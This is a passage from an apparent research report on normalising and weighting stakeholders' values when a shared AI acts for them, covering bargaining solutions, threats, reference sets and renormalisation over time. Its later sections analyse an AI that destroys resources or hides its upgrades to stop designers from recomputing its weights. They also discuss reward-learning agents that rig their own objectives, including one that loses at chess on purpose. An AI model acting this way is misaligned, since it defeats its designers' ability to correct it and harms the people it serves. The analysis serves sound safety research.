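The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is inefficient in this example. On the smaller menu, the only point at which all three people get the same fraction of their best result is (0, 0, 0), so the solution gives everyone nothing, although a coin toss would give them (0.5, 0.5, 1).

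Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, repaired this by making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This solution is efficient, but it is monotonic only across menus that are comparable in a certain sense. It chooses (0.5, 0.5, 1) on the smaller menu, and the third person still drops to 2/3 on Roth's larger menu. A household of two could promise its members that an upgrade to the AI will never hurt either of them as long as their best results don't change, but a household of three could promise this only by sometimes wasting an opportunity or treating its members unequally.

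### Should a group ever prefer a coin toss?

Relative utilitarianism has one advantage over its two scale-invariant rivals. Peitler and Schlag prove (Proposition 5) that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's can result from maximising an expected-utility ranking. Suppose two people want the same indivisible object. Giving it to the first yields utilities of (1, 0), giving it to the second yields (0, 1), and both get 0 if they disagree. Both solutions select a fair coin toss and reject giving the object to either person outright. But in an expected-utility ranking, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both.

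This applies even to a ranking that changes with the menu. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) turns the objection into two axioms. An option chosen when lotteries are impossible must still be among the best when they become possible, and a lottery between two of the best options must also be one of the best. Together with efficiency, scale invariance, and weakened forms of symmetry and Nash's independence axiom, these lead to relative utilitarianism.

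Peitler thinks that handing over the object without a coin toss can seem unfair because of considerations that the theory leaves out. People may enjoy being part of a fair procedure, in which case their utilities should be higher for a public toss than for a secret one. A toss is also a sensible way to break a tie, and relative utilitarianism permits this. Finally, a toss prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but the theory assumes an unbiased one. Peitler also notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

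The best reply in defence of bargaining solutions is that Nash was asking what two rational people should each expect to gain from the chance to bargain, not describing the preferences of a group. He explicitly allowed a fair bargain to be a lottery over who benefits. Ana and Ben each have preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but it doesn't follow that the pair of them must, any more than a contract between two firms has to maximise a single firm's profit.

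The coin toss also makes agreements less sensitive to small changes. Suppose the options are (1, 0.01) and (0, 1). Relative utilitarianism chooses (1, 0.01) because its total is 1.01 rather than 1, so the second person gets 1% of what they could have had and has little reason to agree. If an upgrade to the AI then improves the other option to (0.02, 1), relative utilitarianism switches to it, and the first person's utility falls from 1 to 0.02. With the coin toss, Nash's solution gives each person about 0.5 both before and after the upgrade. Nash wanted the value of a bargaining situation to depend continuously on its description. For a system whose menu keeps changing, this continuity may matter more than having a ranking that satisfies the axioms.

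Self-interested people can still arrive at the relative utilitarian outcome. Peitler describes a game in which everyone proposes an option and claims how good it is for each person, as a fraction of that person's best result. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total claim goes to a vote. Anyone who thinks it overstates their benefit can reject it and receive the claimed amount instead, leaving the others at the disagreement point. Inflated claims therefore tend to fail. But the rules already let a player who rejects a proposal collect an amount measured on the normalised scale, so the game provides a way to carry out the solution without showing that ordinary bargaining would lead to it.

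### When the baseline moves

All four solutions measure gains from a baseline, and greater capability can change that baseline too. For example, if each stakeholder could run a private AI, better AI would improve what they get without an agreement.

Suppose the policies on the menu are worth between 0 and 10 to Ana, and her fallback rises from 0 to 8. The most she can gain from an agreement falls from 10 to 2. A rule that divides by this gain raises her weight from 1/10 to 1/2, so each unit of value to her counts five times as much as before. At a fallback of 9.9, each unit would count a hundred times as much as it did at 0. An upgrade that adds the same amount to her best result and her fallback leaves her weight unchanged, because the weight depends only on the gap between them.

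On the original vacant lot, Ana would refuse the library because it is worth 6 to her and her fallback is worth 8. She would accept a lottery between the park and the library if the park were likely enough. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give the park a 75% chance, which makes the lottery worth 9 to Ana and 1.25 to Ben.

The relative utilitarian result depends on which outcome counts as Ben's best. If that outcome has to be acceptable to Ana, as Peitler and Schlag require, its value to Ben falls from 10 to 2.5. Ben's weight then quadruples while Ana's grows fivefold, so her weight relative to his rises by only 25%, and all the remaining efficient options tie. If the clinic, worth 10 to Ben, still counts as his best outcome, Ana's relative weight rises fivefold and the AI builds the park, which leaves Ben with nothing.

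Many theorists consider it reasonable for a better fallback to help the person who has it. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) derives that solution from a restricted version of Nash's independence axiom and a condition of this kind, which requires that a person not end up worse off when only their fallback improves.

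Whoever chooses the baseline can also determine the shares through that choice alone. If Carla and Dan each get half of the resource when they disagree, no other division makes both of them better off. All four solutions then keep each person's share at 50%, whether there are 10 units or a million.

A fallback can also serve as a floor instead of a starting point. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) subtract individual fallbacks from people's payoffs as usual, but treat what groups could achieve on their own only as constraints on the agreement. If we applied the same idea to Ana alone, the AI would maximise the product of the original gains, subject to Ana getting at least 8. Ana would get 8 and Ben 2.5, compared with 9 and 1.25 when her fallback is subtracted. A floor has no effect unless the outcome would otherwise fall below it, so small improvements in a fallback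 would not change the agreement.

### Threats

A stakeholder can also improve their position by making somebody else's fallback worse. Nash excluded this in 1950 by assuming that neither person could affect the other without that person's consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where threats matter.

*Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* describes such situations as having two stages. People first choose what they will do if there is no agreement, and a settlement rule then determines the outcome from those choices. Suppose two people divide 10 units that they value equally, and both get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution gives them 5 each. Now one of them commits to an action that would make the other person lose 4 units and themselves lose 1 if they disagree. The disagreement point becomes (−4, −1), and the solution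 gives 3.5 to the target and 6.5 to the person making the threat. If the target would lose 11 units instead of 4, the solution would give them nothing. Nobody has to carry out the threat in either case.

Greater capability makes this worse if stakeholders can direct the AI when they disagree, because it gives them more ways to do a lot of harm while losing little themselves, such as option D. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), Nash's solution chooses the compromise, B, and D is irrelevant. If stakeholder 2 can make D the disagreement point, Nash's solution chooses C, which is stakeholder 2's favourite and worth 0 to stakeholder 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives stakeholder 1 only 0.04. An egalitarian solution leaves stakeholder 1 at −8.5, because both stakeholders must gain equally over D and stakeholder 2 can gain at most 0.5.

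In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor looks for rules that reward threats less. Diffractor starts from a setup in which both players choose a fallback strategy, and the disagreement point is the result of playing those strategies against each other. Diffractor proposes ways to make these fallbacks kinder, but treats the problem as open.

Using fallbacks only as floors would remove the benefit of threatening D. Lowering stakeholder 1's floor from 0 to −9 has no effect on an agreement that gives them 0.6. However, a designer still has to choose a point from which to measure gains, and that requires distinguishing threats from legitimate refusals. A worker who might strike and an extortionist who might burn down the factory both lower the owner's fallback, and all four formulas treat them alike if the losses are equal.

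## Over which set of options should values be normalised?

Just as a bargaining solution needs a baseline, a normaliser needs a *reference set*, the set of options over which it is computed. So far the reference set has mostly been the AI's menu, but it could be much narrower or much wider.

Amartya Sen distinguished narrow from broad comparisons. A *narrow* rule looks only at the options in the present decision, so each decision gets its own scale. Lockhart's version of range normalisation works this way. A *broad* rule uses one scale for every decision the agent might face. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose averaging each stakeholder's normaliser over all the menus that might come up:

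Nᵢ = P(M₁)Nᵢ(M₁) + P(M₂)Nᵢ(M₂) + …

Here P(M₁) is the probability of facing menu M₁. The probabilities come from a *fundamental prior*, which is the agent's beliefs before it has any evidence. The scale stays fixed because this prior never changes.

### How narrow rules produce cycles

As in the kindergarten example, range normalisation amounts to a majority vote when only two options are available, with each stakeholder's vote counting in proportion to their assigned weight. The other normalisers have the same effect if the two options are equally likely. The random dictator rule exaggerates the majority's lead, but the majority still wins.

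Majority votes can go round in a circle, as in Arrow's example of disarmament, cold war and hot war. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord turn this into a general proof against narrow rules. They imagine someone who has 40% confidence in one moral theory and 30% in each of two others:

| Option | Theory 1 (40%) | Theory 2 (30%) | Theory 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
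| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, theories 1 and 3 favour B, which wins by 70% to 30%. If only B and C are available, C wins by the same margin. But if only C and A are available, theories 2 and 3 favour A, which wins by 60% to 40%. The proof covers any narrow rule that treats the two options alike, because with only two options such a rule can use only which one each theory ranks higher.

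Cycles can leave everyone worse off. Suppose an AI following a narrow rule starts with A, and every stakeholder loses 0.1 units each time it switches options. The AI switches to B when offered it, then to C, then back to A, by which point each stakeholder has lost 0.3 units. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, likewise objects that Lockhart's rule can lead to courses of action that are worse than others the agent could have followed.

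A broad rule avoids the cycle because the weights are the same for every pair. If the three pairs are equally likely to come up, each theory has an average range of 4/3, so the original numbers are already on a common scale. The expected values are then 1.1 for C, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for A. C now beats A because the two options differ by two units under theory 1 and by only one unit under each of the other theories.

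MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the cycles as a reason to reject narrow rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. An AI that foresaw all three offers could treat them as a single decision and keep A.

### Decisions that matter more to some stakeholders

They put more emphasis on a second argument. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. A narrow rule cannot reflect this difference, because it gives both theories the same amount at stake in every decision. Sepielli (2006) had already raised this objection to Lockhart in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

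Suppose an agent has 60% confidence in utilitarianism and 40% in Kantianism, and the two theories disagree about every decision it faces. Half of the decisions are about whether to lie. In each of these, 1 unit is at stake under utilitarianism and 9 under Kantianism. The other half are about how to spend a budget, with 9 units at stake under utilitarianism and 1 under Kantianism.

Under narrow range normalisation, utilitarianism wins every decision by 60% to 40%. Under the broad rule, both theories have an average range of 5, so one unit of either counts the same before the agent weights them by its confidence in each. Kantianism then wins the decisions about lying, by 3.6 to 0.6, and utilitarianism wins those about the budget, by 5.4 to 0.4.

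The broad result depends on how often each kind of decision comes up. If decisions about lying become more common, Kantianism's average range grows and each of its units counts for less. But the agent would start to lie only if these decisions made up about 95% of all decisions, so a rough estimate of the frequencies would be enough in this example.

### One large decision or many small ones

An agent could also allow for different stakes by treating several choices as one. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) shows how much this can change the answer. In its example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She has equal confidence in total utilitarianism and in common-sense morality.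 Each cell below gives the value according to utilitarianism, then the value according to common-sense morality.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Utilitarianism slightly favours killing one person, but on that theory the donation decision matters 19 times as much as the killing decision. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping homeless people, but on that theory the killing decision matters 19 times as much as the donation decision.

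If Jenny treats this as a single decision with four options, and measures gains from each theory's worst result on the Pareto frontier, Nash's solution is to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which gives each theory 9 out of a possible 10. If she treats it as two decisions, Nash's solution is to toss a fair coin for each. Both theories then get 0 on average, and there is a 25% chance of the outcome worth −9 to both.

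In principle, Jenny could avoid the problem by treating her whole life as one decision, but nobody can do this in practice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore think a usable theory should give the same answer under many ways of dividing up a problem. Nash's solution doesn't, which they count against it. They say that adding up the theories' values, weighted by confidence, doesn't have this problem as long as every theory agrees the choices are separable. Partly for this reason, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of adding.

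This defence of adding works only if the scale is the same however Jenny divides the problem. On the scale in the table, she would let the two die and reduce extinction risk whether she took the choices together or separately, because 19 outweighs 1 each time. But if she normalised the range separately for each choice, both choices would be ties. She could then kill one person and help homeless people, which is worth −9 to both theories. Narrow range normalisation is therefore as sensitive to the division as Nash's solution.

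This matters for an AI that is getting better at planning because, under a narrow rule, considering more choices together changes the scale even if no single choice gains an option. Both theories would benefit from this in Jenny's case, but it can also leave one side worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about one choice, which is worth 1 unit to each of them. Nine other choices matter only to Ana, and each is worth 1 unit to her. If the AI takes the choices one at a time, Ana gets her way in the nine, and the disputed choice is a tie, which gives her a half-chance of winning it. If the AI takes all ten together, Ana's range is 10 and Ben's is 1, so Ana loses the disputed choice because she cares about more things.

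Some philosophers who favour bargaining would define the decision problem to include everything the agent can decide at one time. This gives a natural boundary for people, whose capacity to plan is fairly stable. For an AI, the boundary would move every time its planning improved.

### What the broad rule requires

Under the broad rule, the weights depend on probabilities instead of on how decisions are divided up. Suppose the AI might be able to build the hospital on the vacant lot by the time it has to choose. The hospital raises Ben's range from 10 to 40 and leaves Ana's at 10, so Ben's average range depends on how likely the hospital is to be available. If the AI can in fact build only the park, the library or the clinic, it builds the library only if the prior chance of the hospital being available was below 1 in 12. Above that, Ben's weight is so low that the AI builds the park.

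Ben therefore has a reason to insist that the hospital was never realistic, and Ana has a reason to say that it was likely. This claim wouldn't hurt Ben if the hospital became possible after all, because the hospital wins whatever probability it is assigned.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recognise that people have different priors. They reply that any method of combining people's preferences already needs a single set of probabilities, because John Broome showed that when people disagree about probabilities, collective preferences can't be both coherent and respectful of unanimity. So they think the broad rule creates no additional problem. They seem right that a common prior is needed, but the broad rule gives people more to argue about. The forecast affects what the AI expects its actions to achieve, as it would with fixed weights, but it also affects how much each person counts.

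Errors about future capability can be especially serious, because a few very large sets of options may determine the average. Suppose an AI will divide a resource between Carla, who values every unit equally, and Dan, whose utility is logarithmic. It will probably have 1,000 units, but there is a small chance that it will have a million. The next table shows Dan's share if the AI has 1,000 units.

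| Prior chance of a million units | Dan's share of 1,000 units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 29% |
| 1% | 100% |

A 1% chance of a million units multiplies Carla's average range by 11 and raises Dan's by only 1%. Her weight falls so far that Dan gets everything if the AI has only 1,000 units. If the AI gets the million units, he gets about 0.16% of them. Carla's share depends on whether the chance of a breakthrough is 0.1% or 1%, and forecasters would find it hard to tell those apart.

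The average is also hard to compute. Applying the broad rule requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all the options the agent might ever face, whereas a narrow rule requires only a comparison with the alternatives at hand. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this difficulty. They say they are looking for a criterion of what is right under uncertainty, and that the best procedure for people to follow is a separate question.

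The designers of an AI must also answer that separate question. They could estimate the average from a random sample of menus, but the sample may miss the menus that most affect the average. If 1% of menus have a million units, a sample of 100 menus has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The AI would then give Dan 14% of 1,000 units, when it would have given him all of them if it had used the true average.

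### Every conceivable option

One could avoid forecasting by normalising over all conceivable options, however unlikely. Peitler and Schlag's setting rule, for example, uses every option that counts as possible. Sepielli considers a version of Lockhart's rule that compares theories over all conceivable situations, but finds serious flaws in it as well.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that the value of an option may depend on the alternatives. Under a given moral theory, rescuing one stranger might be good when nobody else could be saved, but wrong when saving two would have been just as easy. The rescue then has no single value to include in the set. One could list "rescuing one when two could be saved" as a separate option, but the set would then have to contain every combination of an action and its alternatives.

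A total utilitarian who always wants more happy lives causes the same difficulty here as under the setting rule. The range of their values over conceivable options is infinite, and dividing by it gives total utilitarianism no weight against any theory whose values have limits. Two theories with infinite ranges can't be compared this way at all. One could include only physically possible options, but the scale would then depend on facts about the universe that nobody knows precisely.

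The set would also contain every conceivable atrocity. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the effect of terrible options with the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do.

| Proposal | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
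| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If we have equal confidence in the two views, range normalisation favours eradicating the disease when nobody submits the rat proposal. If somebody does submit it, the range of the first view grows from 10 to 70, and the cash transfers score higher, 1.86 to 1.83. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it very plausible that an application nobody would fund should make no difference.

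A broad rule stops a single application from having this effect. But as they note, it also seems desirable for the choice not to depend on whether the wider set contains such options. Each time a worse way of tormenting animals is counted as conceivable, the view that animals matter loses more weight. They suggest measuring the spread of values only along the Pareto frontier, which solves this problem but brings back the difficulties with the frontier range rule.

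### Whose abilities count

One could also normalise values over what a particular agent is able to do, which falls between the options at hand and everything conceivable. The commenter put this choice to Armstrong in 2019, and the answer can make a large difference. Suppose an AI with 1,000 units of resources acts for one person, who gives equal weight to two values. One value rises in proportion to resources, like Carla's utility, and the other rises with their logarithm, like Dan's. The AI normalises each value by its range over what the chosen agent could achieve. The amounts in the table are invented.

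| Whose abilities set the scale | Units that agent commands | Share for the logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| This person | 10 | 0.3% |
| A typical person | 100 | 2.1% |
| The AI | 1,000 | 14% |
| The most capable person alive | 10,000 | 100% |
| An unboundedly capable agent | no limit | 100% |

Armstrong chose the first row. The commenter's objection, that people with the same values but different abilities would get different results, is stronger when two such people share an AI. Suppose both want as many units as possible for themselves, and without the AI one could get 10 units and the other 1,000. If each person's own abilities set their scale, the less capable person's units count 100 times as much, and the AI gives that person everything. Someone who wants to help the less powerful might like this result, but the method is crude and rewards people for seeming helpless.

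Using a typical person's abilities removes the difference between these two people, but the scale still changes over time because typical abilities rise as better tools spread. If everyone gets access to a powerful AI, the second row of the table moves towards the third. Using the abilities of the most capable person alive makes everybody's weights depend on that person's success.

Armstrong replied that the scale should reflect everything at stake, including the effects of any AI the person is about to program. Taken literally, this answers much of the objection. If two people are about to hand control to the same AI, they have nearly the same stake in what it does, even if one of them could achieve far more alone. Both would then use the third row, so their identical values would get identical weights.

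But on this reading, the weights depend on the AI's capability instead of the person's. They also depend on when someone calculates them, because a person's stake rises sharply once a powerful AI is about to act on their instructions. If the person had fixed the weights before expecting to use an AI, the first row would apply again.

Normalising over the AI's own options has the advantage that the scale covers the outcomes the AI will choose between. Normalising over an unbounded agent's options would set the scale permanently, but outcomes that the AI can't bring about would then determine how it treats the ones it can. In the example, the value that rises in proportion to resources gets nothing only because a hypothetical agent could have done so much more for it.

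### Cases that everyone scores alike

Other methods compare moral theories without a reference set. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes a method from Jacob Ross, who picks two outcomes that the theories don't disagree about and makes the gap between them the same size on each theory's scale. Christian Tarsney's related method uses a source of value that the theories share, such as pleasure. New options don't change these scales, because the agreed cases stay the same.

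However, scaling theories to agree about one case can give one of them enormous weight in others. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe someone who is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life has the same value in both theories, which seems a natural assumption, then a lie is as bad as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, even after allowing for the tiny confidence. This person should therefore not lie even to save the whole human race.

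The case used to match two theories also matters. If average and total utilitarianism are matched so that making the only person in a one-person world happier counts equally under both, then raising everyone's welfare by the same amount in a world of 8 billion people counts 8 billion times as much under total utilitarianism as under average utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism then determines almost every decision. If the two are instead matched in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision. Matching them at today's population would give equal weight to raising everyone's welfare now, but total utilitarianism would dominate again if an AI made it possible to settle other planets.

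## What goes wrong if the weights are recomputed later?

After choosing a reference set, designers still have to decide when to compute the normalisers and whether to recompute them as circumstances change. Renormalising keeps the weights in line with what the AI can currently do, but an AI that renormalises may make a plan today knowing that it will abandon it later, even if nothing surprising happens and nobody's values change. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

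### Plans that won't last

Armstrong gave an extreme example in the January 2019 discussion about human capability. One person holds two values. The quick value becomes either 0 or 1 within a day, and after that nothing the person does can raise or lower it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. The slow value stays at 0 unless the person performs the same act every day for ten years, which raises it to 1. With range normalisation and equal assigned weights, the trouble develops as follows:

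1. Today both values have a range of 1, so a unit of each counts the same. The best plan is to bring the quick value to 1 and start on the daily act.
2. Two days later the quick value has a remaining range of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The slow value still has a range of 1 if the person has kept up the daily act.
3. If the person renormalises, a unit of the quick value now counts at least 5 billion times as much as a unit of the slow one.
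4. Suppose that continuing the daily act would cost the person everything that remains of the quick value. By the original weights this loss is negligible. By the new weights it cancels the whole benefit of ten years' work, and if the person had assigned even slightly more weight to the quick value, they would give up the daily act.

The person could have predicted all of this on the first day. The reversal happens because the new range covers only what can still change, so renormalising favours whichever value has the least left at stake. Stakeholders who share an AI would have the same problem. If the AI builds Ana's park and all she has left to care about is the colour of a bench, worth 0.1 units, her range falls from 10 to 0.1. The bench's colour then counts for as much as a clinic that Ben still hopes for.

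Armstrong concluded that one should normalise only once, at a specific time. The commenter objected that people who do this will almost certainly regret it, which strongly suggests that the idea is flawed. The commenter preferred to keep options open and use normalisation as a second-best method when time pressure or competition forces a choice.

Armstrong replied that any normalisation based on how much difference the future can make has this feature. Normalising at an ideal moment in the past, before people knew their circumstances, would still mean choosing a moment. He added that this isn't regret in the usual sense, because the person hasn't discovered a mistake about the world. They still hold both values but would now trade one for the other at a different rate.

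MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord faced a similar choice in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, when they decided which probabilities their broad rule should use. Using the agent's current beliefs would change the scale whenever the agent learned something. They argue that the agent could then be required to choose an option while knowing that, having chosen it, they would wish they had chosen another. They consider this a problem even though people with different priors already get different scales, and it is one of their reasons for using the fundamental prior instead. In Armstrong's terms, that prior is one more choice of moment, but one that nobody can delay or hurry to suit themselves.

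### Finding out how big the universe is

Normalising once prevents the reversal in the ten-year example, but it can still lead to regret when the AI learns what resources it has. For example, Dai's agent in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* shifts its effort towards or away from total utilitarianism once it learns the size of the universe. Armstrong proposed normalising separately for each possible size instead.

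The earlier example shows what Carla and Dan get on average under each approach when the AI is equally likely to have 10 or 1,000 units to divide between them. The averages are this report's own calculations.

| | Carla's units, if there are 10 or 1,000 | Dan's units, if there are 10 or 1,000 | Carla's average utility | Dan's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed before the AI learns the size | 0 or 892.5 | 10 or 107.5 | **446** | **3.54** |
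| Separate weights for each size | 6.8 or 856.3 | 3.2 or 143.7 | 432 | 3.20 |

Before they know whether there will be 10 units or 1,000, Carla and Dan both do better with fixed weights. A unit is worth the same to Carla in either case, but it is worth far more to Dan when there are only 10. With fixed weights, they in effect make a trade that separate weights would cancel. Carla gives up 6.8 units if there are 10, and Dan gives up about 36 if there are 1,000.

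Once they learn the size, one of them will want to renormalise. Carla will if there are 10 units, because she gets nothing, and Dan will if there are 1,000. Both could have foreseen this and still preferred the fixed weights, so the commenter's objection is weaker than it seems. A bargain can be good even if someone will foreseeably regret it, just as house insurance can be worth buying even though people often never make a claim. In this example, the method that avoids the regret leaves both people worse off on average.

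Dai's 2014 post describes a more dramatic trade. Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve is an egoist. They think the universe is equally likely to support about 10¹²⁰ computations or a vastly larger number. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the smaller number is right, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if the larger number is right. Tom accepts these terms because, by his values, money could do far more good in the larger universe.

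The delegates in Dai's moral parliament would have traded in the same way. Cosmologists now favour the smaller number, so the delegates who care about astronomical waste would have lost their votes. Yet Dai still seemed to care about astronomical waste, and asked whether one should act as though the delegates had made these deals when they never had.

The same doubt applies to normalising at an imaginary moment in the past. If Carla and Dan had really agreed to the fixed weights, Dan could hold Carla to the agreement when only 10 units turned up. If they never agreed, she can reply that she is being held to a bet she didn't make. In the discussion of the post, Dai pointed out that if such trades are forbidden, an agent will probably end up choosing some options that none of its moral theories prefers to an available alternative. Another participant noted that a parliament that decides one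 action at a time misses trades across time. A parliament that decides everything at once avoids this, but it must also plan for changes in the agent's confidence in each theory.

### What an AI would give up to keep its weights

So far we have discussed only people's regret. An AI that expects its designers to renormalise the weights also has a reason to prevent this, if it judges its plans by its current weights. An original calculation with Carla and Dan shows how strong this reason can be.

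Suppose the designers set the weights when there were 10 units, so that each of Carla's units counts for 1/10 and Dan's utility counts for 1/ln(11). The AI then gains access to 1,000 units, and the designers plan to renormalise before the AI divides them.

1. If the weights stay as they are, the AI gives Dan 3.17 units and Carla 996.83. By the current weights, this scores 99.68 + 0.60 = 100.28.
2. If the designers renormalise, Dan gets 143.7 units and Carla 856.3. By the current weights, this scores 85.63 + 2.07 = 87.70.
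3. Renormalising therefore costs 12.58 points by the current weights.
4. If the AI destroys some of the units that would have gone to Carla, each one costs it 0.1 points. It would therefore destroy up to 12.58/0.1, or about 126, of the 1,000 units to keep its weights.

Even after the AI destroyed 125 units, Carla would get about 872, more than she would have received after renormalising. Dan would get 3.17 instead of 143.7. Carla might welcome the sabotage, so the designers couldn't count on her to report it.

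The AI would destroy up to about 11 units if the resource had grown to 100, and up to about 72,000 if it had grown to a million. The incentive can be even stronger when the menu shrinks. If the designers set the weights for 1,000 units but only 10 turn out to be available, the AI would give all 10 to Dan. It would destroy as many as 6.6 of them to stop the designers from renormalising, because Dan would still get slightly more than the 3.17 units the new weights would give him.

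The AI could also keep its weights without destroying resources. If the designers rely on the AI's own account of what it can do, it could report that it still has only 10 units, and they would renormalise to the weights it already has. A plan to renormalise after every upgrade therefore gives such an AI a reason to hide its upgrades.

For this to happen, the AI must foresee the change in its weights and be able to affect it, but it need not value the weights for their own sake. An AI that considered only its next decision, or that judged each future decision by the weights in force at that time, would have no such reason to destroy anything.

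### Adding options to move the weights

Stakeholders can also exploit renormalising, because anyone who can add options to the menu can change the weights. As with option D, giving the AI an ability that nobody wants to use can lower the weight of whoever that ability would harm. Stakeholders who can choose which skills the AI acquires can do this on purpose.

On the original vacant lot, the AI builds the library, but Ana would prefer the park. Suppose she asks the AI to learn how to build an incinerator, which is worth 0 to her and −2.6 to Ben. Ben's range rises from 10 to 12.6, so each unit of his value now counts for less than 0.8 of one of Ana's, and the park beats the library. Ana has changed the outcome without lying or making threats, by adding an option that nobody will ever use.

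Ben can respond by having the AI learn to build a nightclub that is worth 0 to him and −2.6 to Ana. This makes their ranges equal again and brings back the library. But if he chooses a nightclub worth −5.2 to Ana, her range becomes 15.2 and the AI builds the clinic, his favourite. Ana then has a reason to find something worse than the incinerator. If neither ends up with an advantage, the AI builds the same library as at the start, but it has learned to do a growing number of harmful things.

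Baselines similarly encourage people to compete in making threats, but those threats matter because the AI or a stakeholder might carry them out if negotiations fail. Range normalisation rewards Ana merely for making the incinerator possible. Switching to the random dictator rule would remove that reward unless somebody named the incinerator as their favourite. However, one commenter suggested that stakeholders might name a worse policy to hurt others' positions, and noted that two of them could coordinate by naming the same one.

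The AI can also add options by choosing which skills to practise or which plans to investigate. A designer who then renormalises the weights over the new set of options lets the AI influence its own objective.

### Learning processes that an agent can influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of influence in general in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an agent that is still learning its *reward function*, which scores its possible histories, while it acts to get a high score. Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer permanently sets the child's reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, while being a doctor is worth only 1 under the doctor's.

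They define two properties that a learning process can have:

- A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it expects to learn, whatever has happened so far.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not alter the answer.

If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, the process is unriggable, because the chances are the same whoever the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the answer.

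Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal and want the other side to win. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and loses deliberately.

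An agent with a riggable process may follow a policy that is sure to do worse than another by every reward function it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. For example, suppose the child loses 1 point under either reward function by asking the mother. The child still asks her and scores 9 as a banker, rather than asking the father and scoring 1 as a doctor. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when one could make the agent do so by relabelling the reward functions, which means replacing them with others in a way that preserves averages.

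They tested the example on a small grid with Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father is nearby, the mother is further away, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The mother's answer counts as correct. The standard agent updates on the first answer it hears. A second agent aims for whatever the mother would say if it followed a fixed default policy of visiting her.

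| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its correct reward | The second agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each parent, independently | asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

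In the second row, the agent's model predicts that either parent would say "doctor". But as long as the agent doesn't ask, its reward function remains an even mixture of the two, and the money is worth 5 under that mixture.

Renormalising over the AI's current menu is riggable whenever the AI can affect the menu or whether the designers renormalise. The agents in the 2020 paper maximise their score under whatever reward function they end up with, unlike the AI that would destroy 126 units, which judged its plans by its present weights.

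An agent of the second kind would behave far worse in the Carla and Dan example. Its final score would be 100.28 if it kept the old weights but only 1.58 if the designers renormalised, because Carla's and Dan's utilities would then be divided by larger numbers. It would therefore destroy up to 987 of the 1,000 units to avoid renormalising. If it destroyed 987, Carla would get 9.8 units instead of 856 and Dan would get 3.2 instead of 144. The result would be worse by both the old weights (1.58 instead of 87.70) and the new ones (0.22 instead of 1.58). In this original example the agent sacrifices reward with certainty, and no relabelling is needed.

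Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. This applies to designers who keep the right to renormalise so that they can correct mistakes or respond to new abilities. If they give this up, they have to get much more right in advance.

### Weights that shift by prior agreement

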